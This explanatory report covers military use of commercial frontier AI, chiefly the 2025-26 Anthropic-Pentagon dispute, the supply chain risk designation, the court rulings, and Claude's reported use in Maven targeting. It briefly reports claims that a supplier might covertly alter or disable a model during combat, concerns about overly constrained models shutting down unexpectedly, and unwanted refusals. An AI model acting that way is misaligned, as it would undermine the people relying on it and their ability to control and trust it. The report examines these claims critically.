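# Military Use of Commercial Frontier AI: Partnership, Coercion and Who Sets the Limits

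## What does it mean for a military to use a commercial AI model, and who can limit that use?

Armed forces in several democracies now use AI models that private companies build and license to them. The licence terms may rule out something the armed force later wants to do. For example, a company might license a model to an army for sorting intelligence reports, under a contract that bars its use in weapons that choose their own targets. If the army later wants to build such a weapon around the model and the company refuses to change the contract, somebody has to decide whether the army may go ahead. It is not obvious whether that should be the company, the generals, a minister, a court or the legislature.

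A real case of this kind arose in the United States in 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) asked the AI company Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic kept two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The lawsuits that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about such arrangements.

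### From the supplier to a classified network

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They are usually built on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from enormous collections of text and then answers written requests, called prompts. They can also carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision when given access to other software. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

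Limits on use matter more for a general-purpose AI model than for most military goods. A torpedo's purpose is clear without a contract clause to define it, but the same language model can draft a supply order, summarise intercepted messages or help to rank targets, and neither party can list every use when they sign the contract.

A model's weights usually reach a classified network through other companies. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) recount that Anthropic partnered in late 2024 with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence users on Amazon Web Services' cloud. As a prime contractor, Palantir contracts directly with the Pentagon and may build a supplier's model into its own product.

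The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how a commercial model enters military use. Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance before it could support classified projects, and the vetting took 18 months. Its part in deploying each new model is to hand the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. Once the Pentagon approves the model, it goes into operational use and stays unchanged, and any successor has to pass the same tests. This account relies on declarations by Anthropic staff, which the government did not rebut. It also covers only one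 supplier, and another could deliver its model differently and keep more access.

When a military gets a model through other companies, the developer's contract terms can reach it through them too. The companies whose platforms supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so an analyst using Claude there could be working under limits that a prime contractor had accepted. The Pentagon also had a direct agreement with Anthropic, a two-year deal from July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

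### Three places where a limit can sit

A supplier's values can enter in training, in safeguards that watch or block requests, and in the usage policy.

The supplier shapes what the model will readily do through training, so a model trained to avoid helping with weapon design may decline such a request on any network. Safeguards are separate checks that run alongside the model. On the commercial version of Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. The usage policy consists of contract terms that list the uses the supplier forbids. For example, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but kept the two restrictions.

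Users see a refusal whether it comes from the model's training or from a separate safeguard. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, encountered refusals in 2025 while using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve the problem. A refusal learned in training is part of the model's weights, so a new contract does not remove it, whereas a safeguard works only where someone has installed it. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the only remaining monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores it records.

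A usage policy cannot physically prevent a military from using a model in prohibited ways. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. The two sides still fell out over the policy, which is understandable because a contract term binds a buyer who intends to keep its word, and an officer who wants to stay within the contract has to plan around it. The government's lawyers also raised training, arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", but the court saw no articulable basis for thinking it would.

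Suppliers can also influence a military customer without building values into the product. Wei and Shu argue that a supplier can threaten to withdraw or reprice access, and can change the model's version. They add that the buyer depends on the supplier's documents to explain what the model did, and that staff adapt their habits to whatever the model does well. Their argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment. The concern about version changes applies more to a service the supplier hosts than to the unchanging copy described in the court record.

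Legislatures and armed forces can limit military use of a model even if its supplier does not. Legislatures pass laws on surveillance and the use of force, and armed forces write rules for themselves, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. An "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for whatever the law permits, removes the supplier's limits and relies on these laws and rules.

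### What a government can do when a supplier refuses

The mildest option is to keep negotiating. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged emails and draft contract language over three months, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its original restrictions.

A government can also buy elsewhere. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, and allowed them to develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Leaving a supplier takes no special powers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case*, lists the ordinary means: ending a contract "for convenience", which does not require the government to show any fault, declining to renew it, or directing a prime contractor on a particular contract not to use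 the supplier. (Rozenshtein was not a neutral observer. He had filed a brief arguing that the supply chain statutes did not fit the dispute.)

The government can also penalize companies. Debarment bars a company from government contracting, after notice and an opportunity to respond. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier from covered contracts. In March 2026, Anthropic became the first American company to receive this designation from the Pentagon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

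A government may go further and legally compel the company to supply what it wants. In the United States, it would most likely use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the act with Anthropic in February 2026.

The most drastic option is for a state to take over the technology by seizing the model's weights or nationalising the company. The weights alone would probably be of limited value. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software; it has to train a new model to replace the old one. A state that seized the weights but lost the engineers would have a working model that fell further behind each month.

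### Where partnership ends and coercion begins

Partnership means acquiring a product on terms that either side is free to refuse, with no penalty beyond losing the contract. Coercive acquisition means obtaining a product, or terms for its use, by threatening penalties or by legal compulsion. A buyer in a partnership can negotiate or buy elsewhere, but plainly cannot compel the seller or seize the product. Some penalties are harder to classify because they look much like a decision not to buy.

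The Pentagon can decline to buy a company's AI model without coercing the company, and nobody in the American litigation argued otherwise. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* of March 2026, Judge Rita Lin said the choice of AI product was the Pentagon's to make and noted that Anthropic agreed. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. The Pentagon's size gives it bargaining power that smaller customers lack, and losing its business may hurt a supplier badly, but the lost sale alone is not a penalty for refusing its terms.

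Excluding a supplier from other firms' contracts may be coercion, depending largely on how far the exclusion reaches. When the Pentagon tells one prime contractor to leave a model out of one system, it is specifying what it wants to buy. By contrast, Hegseth's public order of 27 February 2026 barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, the order covered a firm that sells boots to the army and uses Claude to answer customers' emails. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called this a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on third parties to shun the target, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

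The formal designation falls somewhere in between. According to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department told the court that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon contract, and that contractors could still use Claude for other work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon made a second designation under a different law and also barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. A defender can fairly describe such an exclusion as a buyer deciding what goes into its own systems. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the designation would follow unless the company accepted "all lawful uses" by a set deadline, and using the exclusion as a threat to get a signature makes it a penalty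 for refusing to sign.

The direct agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including the boycott, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. That estimate was never tested, because an injunction limited the measures within a month. But even if it was several times too high, the threatened loss was much larger than the contract.

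US constitutional law makes a related distinction between the government's contractual power and its sovereign power. When the government ends or refuses to award a contract, it acts as a buyer, and courts give it more latitude over a contractor's speech. The district court held that punishing a company as a public example to others was an exercise of sovereign power.

A coercive measure can still be lawful, as a valid order under the Defense Production Act would be. The district court struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic in August 2026, and a month later an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

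NSPM-11 directs agencies to terminate contracts and subcontracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. A single termination is only a lost sale, but a company that resists one agency's demands might lose its business with all of them, which would differ little from a penalty.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

There is little open disagreement about who decides on military operations, which is a separate question from who decides what a company must sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A day later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over those decisions. Amodei was describing a product his company would not sell for certain purposes, while Hegseth treated that condition of sale as a form of control over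 the operations themselves.

A government may have sole authority to order a strike without having any claim on a particular company's product to carry it out, and a company that declines to sell gains no authority over the strike. Some firm defenders of the Pentagon accept this much. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the designation, and objects to a supplier that sells to the military and then reserves control over lawful military uses.

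So the dispute is about selling with conditions. If a term is written in advance, planners know what they cannot use the tool for and can choose another. A term that requires the supplier's consent case by case is more intrusive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its restrictions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if a commander has to call a company during an operation, the company has a part in that decision.

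How a military uses a model also affects who can limit that use when the model is hard to replace quickly. If a headquarters has built its daily work around one model, the supplier can limit what that headquarters can do by refusing to provide it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court majority, described a related danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

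A state that uses a commercial AI model risks losing what Wei and Shu call "decision sovereignty", which is control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are divided among models, which version runs, what the model refuses, what the logs record, and who gives final approval. They note that a state can lose this control even when a human approves every action, if the supplier has already determined which options that person sees. They propose that the state own the overall system and treat each model as a replaceable part. An armed force with a second model ready could then comply with the first supplier's terms and send the forbidden task to the second model, if that model's supplier allowed it.

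## Why do armed forces buy frontier AI, and what do they use it for?

An armed force with its own frontier model would not have to accept any supplier's terms. The Pentagon once relied on models it had put together itself, though on a small scale. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. They used what James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, called "homebrew, bespoke models". Mazol said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the commercial models that followed.

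### Why buy and not build

Cost is the obvious reason for armed forces to buy frontier AI rather than train their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and in 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put some models then in training at closer to $1 billion. Companies rarely disclose the figure for their newest models. The Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each had a ceiling of $200 million. Even at the full $800 million, they would not have paid for training one model at Amodei's figure. The companies can sell access for so little because many other customers share the cost.

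Still, the Pentagon spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could probably find the money. Computing power is harder to get. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme under which the government would own secure data centres and contractors would run them. The restriction is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds, because most of the training could use unclassified text in ordinary data centres and only the later stages, which involve secret material, would need secure ones.

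Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for AI companies, which can pay far more than the government. In NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to attract AI specialists. It also ordered work on a "strategic reserve" of outside experts the government could call on.

Buying also helps armed forces keep up with the leading companies, which release new models every few months. A government model that took two years to build would be out of date by the time it was finished, and its builders would already need to be working on the next one. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that national security staff get models as advanced as those available to the public.

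A government that wanted its own frontier model would need a permanent organisation with secure data centres, a large specialist staff, and money for the next model before it had finished the current one. NSPM-11 permits internal development but names no agency to build a frontier model and sets no budget or date. It did call for a computing plan within 90 days, to include secure facilities and a test range, subject to funding from Congress. It also directed the Energy Department to develop national security uses of AI through its Genesis Mission, partly with private companies.

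An agency could use the same permission for a much smaller project, such as adapting an open model, whose weights anyone can download. No supplier could then withdraw the model, and adapting it would cost a fraction of what building a new one would. But open models have generally trailed the best commercial ones.

Officials also want to adopt AI quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recounts Emil Michael's argument that the Pentagon has historically used AI too little. Annett and Giordano, writing from the National Defense University but in their own names, warn that competition with rival states can make an armed force less patient about evaluating what it adopts.

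### Project Maven and the companies' return to defence

The Pentagon's use of commercial AI for intelligence work goes back to Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up in April 2017. Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to analyse drone video. Google was one of the contractors, with a contract worth about $9 million. In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Palantir took over Google's work on the project.

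Between January 2024 and February 2025, the large AI companies loosened their restrictions on military and intelligence work. OpenAI moved first, deleting a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it could grant selected government agencies exceptions to its usage policy, for example for foreign intelligence analysis. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir the same month. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By July 2025, when the Pentagon signed its four agreements, most of the leading American developers did some defence work.

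Anthropic was an early and willing participant. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that his company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Fortune (2026) reported that he told CBS News that Anthropic accepted 98 to 99 per cent of the military's use cases. This is his own estimate, and it presumably counts kinds of use without weighting them by their importance to the Pentagon.

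### Office work on GenAI.mil

Most military users access frontier AI through GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to Pentagon personnel. Defense Secretary Hegseth launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. He told staff in a memo to make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day" (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The site handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

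OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. The military version of ChatGPT is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress. Staff have also used it to build about 100,000 agents, which are AI tools set up to carry out tasks for them.

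The published user numbers for GenAI.mil are hard to reconcile. In mid-June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million by early July. On 22 September, Mazol said 1.7 million people had ever used the site and estimated that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed its headline figure to another senior official.

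The number of weekly users cannot exceed the total number of users to date, so Mazol was perhaps repeating the July figure, from before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The June figure for "daily" users seems to be a count of everyone who had tried the site. The estimate of half a million regular users is probably the best guide to how far the Pentagon depends on the site, though it too comes from one official.

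None of this is combat, and a soldier who loses access to one chatbot can usually open another. That may change as the Pentagon carries out its plan to extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began as a tool for sorting drone video and has grown into the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which commanders use to follow a battle and choose targets. The system collects data from satellites, drones, intercepted communications and other sources. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it. Image recognition software marks possible targets on a map that also shows friendly forces and no-strike sites. Staff can approve or reject each target and rank the ones they approve. The system suggests which aircraft and munitions to assign, and can send approved targets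 to the units that will strike them.

Language models, a later addition, answer staff's plain-English questions about large collections of documents and draft assessments that an analyst would otherwise write. "Maven" therefore covers several kinds of AI, some years older than Claude, and a report that Maven did something does not establish that a frontier model did it.

The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, which Mazol attributed to the war with Iran. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting too (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming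 the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to $1.3 billion in 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. With the older systems gone, commanders have fewer alternatives if a component of Maven fails or its supplier withdraws it. It is also hard for outsiders to learn who is responsible for the system. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the program (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

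### Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid on Caracas. The following month The Wall Street Journal and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The reporters did not establish what Claude was used for, which could have been anything from summarising intelligence to helping with live planning. Anthropic said it had found no violation of its usage policy, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the company can see little of such use.

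The evidence on Iran is firmer, at least for Maven. The war began on 28 February 2026, and Central Command announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. Stanley said publicly in September that Maven had helped the military strike those 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day).

The evidence for Claude's role comes mainly from journalism. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, report that Central Command's version of Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) adds that these tools ranked targets and helped match weapons to them. Central Command declined to comment on specific systems, according to the newsletter Natural20. But when an interviewer asked Amodei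 about Claude's role in hitting more targets, he did not dispute that it had one, and answered that he supported making the US military more effective because strength deters wars. The claim that the military used Claude is therefore well supported, even though President Trump had issued an order the day before the war began for agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets a language model proposed. Many may have come from lists that intelligence agencies compiled years before the war. The total also doesn't measure whether the targets were well chosen. That question worried Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director. He told a Stanford workshop in June that officers might use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Hamza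 Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, fears that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" at such speeds.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a death toll of at least 175 in March, while a later United Nations mission reported 157. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

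Turse reported that Pentagon investigators had concluded early on that the United States fired the missile, and had blamed a "targeting error". The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon opened a fuller inquiry in March but had not published its findings by late October.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. In June, Bloomberg reported, as relayed by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, that an intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier that the site, once listed as military, had become a school. The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the correction never reached commanders. This failure predates the use of Claude in Maven and would have misled a human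 planner just as easily.

Bloomberg's longer investigation in September drew on officials involved in the unpublished review. They attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline names only AI, one of the four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

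If that is right, AI software was involved in choosing the target. It is still not public whether Claude or any other language model contributed to the recommendation, or whether Maven simply passed on an old database entry. It is also unknown how long anyone spent checking the site before approving the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. Central Command has since tightened its targeting checks and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

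In the June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He still maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and he thought the military had followed it. The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. His two statements are compatible, since he could have learned that a person approved the strike without learning what Claude contributed, but he offered no evidence that anyone had told him a person had approved it.

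On his reading, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare depends entirely on who makes the final decision. A model could recommend a school as a target based on outdated records, an officer could approve it after a glance, and neither step would breach the company's terms.

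## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what did the courts decide?

The dispute over Claude began in autumn 2025, months before the war with Iran, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its office software, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic that the company would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses".

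Until then the restrictions had caused little trouble. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In June 2025 the government gave Claude its highest security certification for unclassified cloud work. In July the Pentagon signed its agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, arranged to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Most of this chronology comes from the August 2026 ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which drew on undisputed facts. The court found no mention in the government's files of Anthropic as a supply chain risk before late February 2026.

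### Three months of emails

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December 2025, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei's case was largely technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that using it for mass surveillance could gather more information about Americans than the user intended. He also made a legal argument that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would protect people least against surveillance, his main worry. On 15 January he told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models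 behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department conducted operations.

The company also had a less technical objection, that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose. A better model might therefore have resolved some of Amodei's objections but not others. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

Both sides were also arguing in public. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he gave an interview on the subject to The New York Times. Newspapers reported both positions, citing unnamed sources. Amodei and Michael both mentioned the "noise" in their emails but kept exchanging drafts.

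### The ultimatum and the directives of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not contest. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He did not call the model unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

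These threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply chain risk designation implies that a product is too dangerous to use, while an order under the Defense Production Act implies that it is essential. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier is most dangerous when its product is hard to replace. That worry about dependence is reasonable, but it has little to do with sabotage, which the designation law Hegseth first cited was written to prevent.

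Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

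Hegseth posted a little over an hour after Trump. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, told all Pentagon contractors to stop doing business with the company, and required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal".

Agencies that had no part in the dispute immediately moved to stop working with Anthropic. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced it was dropping Claude. A State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

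### The Michael memo

Michael also wrote the government's case against the company in a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the outcome.

In the memo, Michael wrote that the risk grew first when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and then when it claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said it grew further when the company began to behave "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally when its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military system during active operations. He also warned of a technical risk that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during combat.

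By "approval role", Michael meant the exceptions that the Pentagon would have had to request by phone. He did not explain this until 24 March, in a declaration to the court. Offering exceptions loosens a ban, but Michael objected to having to ask for them.

Michael told the California court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a military operation with a company that supplied operational software to the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeals court opinion, adds that press reports in the court file named the company as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Nobody has established whether the executive was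 asking if Claude was competent for the task, or if the task was legal or moral. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February directives that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael identified no step Anthropic had taken to prevent it.

Michael's technical argument changed within weeks. On 17 March he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers had told the court that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

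The lawyers also pointed to an internal memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon and called its safeguards "safety theater". The news site The Information published the memo on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it is poor evidence of why he signed it.

### "Very close", and then removal

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Anthropic received notice under two laws on 4 March, though it told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the underlying determinations until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

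On the morning of 4 March Michael also emailed Amodei to say he had reviewed the latest draft with the department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here", he wrote, adding that he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. Two days earlier he had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

It is hard to believe that Michael expected sabotage from a company with which he was about to sign a contract. But his email is equally consistent with two explanations of why the Pentagon acted. Officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out and been content to do business with it afterwards, or they may have been using the designation to get Anthropic to sign. The two courts that heard the case later disagreed on much the same question.

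The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with suppliers. The California ruling dates the order to 5 March and the appeals court to 6 March, so the period ended at the beginning of September. It is unclear how much had been removed by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told the California court that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. In late August, the California court still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use".

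Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's next model. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports cited by the California court, at about the same time the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos and the White House budget office worked on rules for wider use.

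The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon. Officials may have thought that searching software for weaknesses carried less risk than planning operations, or that Mythos was too useful to refuse. The government gave the court no evidence about their reasoning.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had used two laws against it. Congress passed both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems, and each has its own definition of a supply chain risk.

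| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a national security system | A similar list that also includes the word "manipulate" |
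| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires no advance notice | Advance notice, unless the secretary invokes urgency |
| Court that reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the 2018 law, an excluded company has 60 days from its notice to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, for review. No trial judge hears the case first. Anthropic took its other challenges, including those to the presidential directive and Hegseth's boycott, to the federal district court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin presided.

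The early rulings favoured opposite sides. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation before 27 February while the case continued. She called the government's conduct "Orwellian", a word that Swift (2026), in *Anthropic battle against Defense Department designation moves to DC Circuit*, considered strikingly blunt for a judge. Her order neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from changing suppliers.

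On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order, in which the judges already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision.

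Anthropic therefore spent the spring with one designation suspended and the other in force. The injunction protected its business with civilian agencies and with contractors' other customers, but Claude was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the California case without a trial, finding that the important facts were not in dispute. Anthropic won on all but one of its claims, though some of the agencies it had sued were not held liable.

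Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment protects speech from government punishment. A company that alleges retaliation has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

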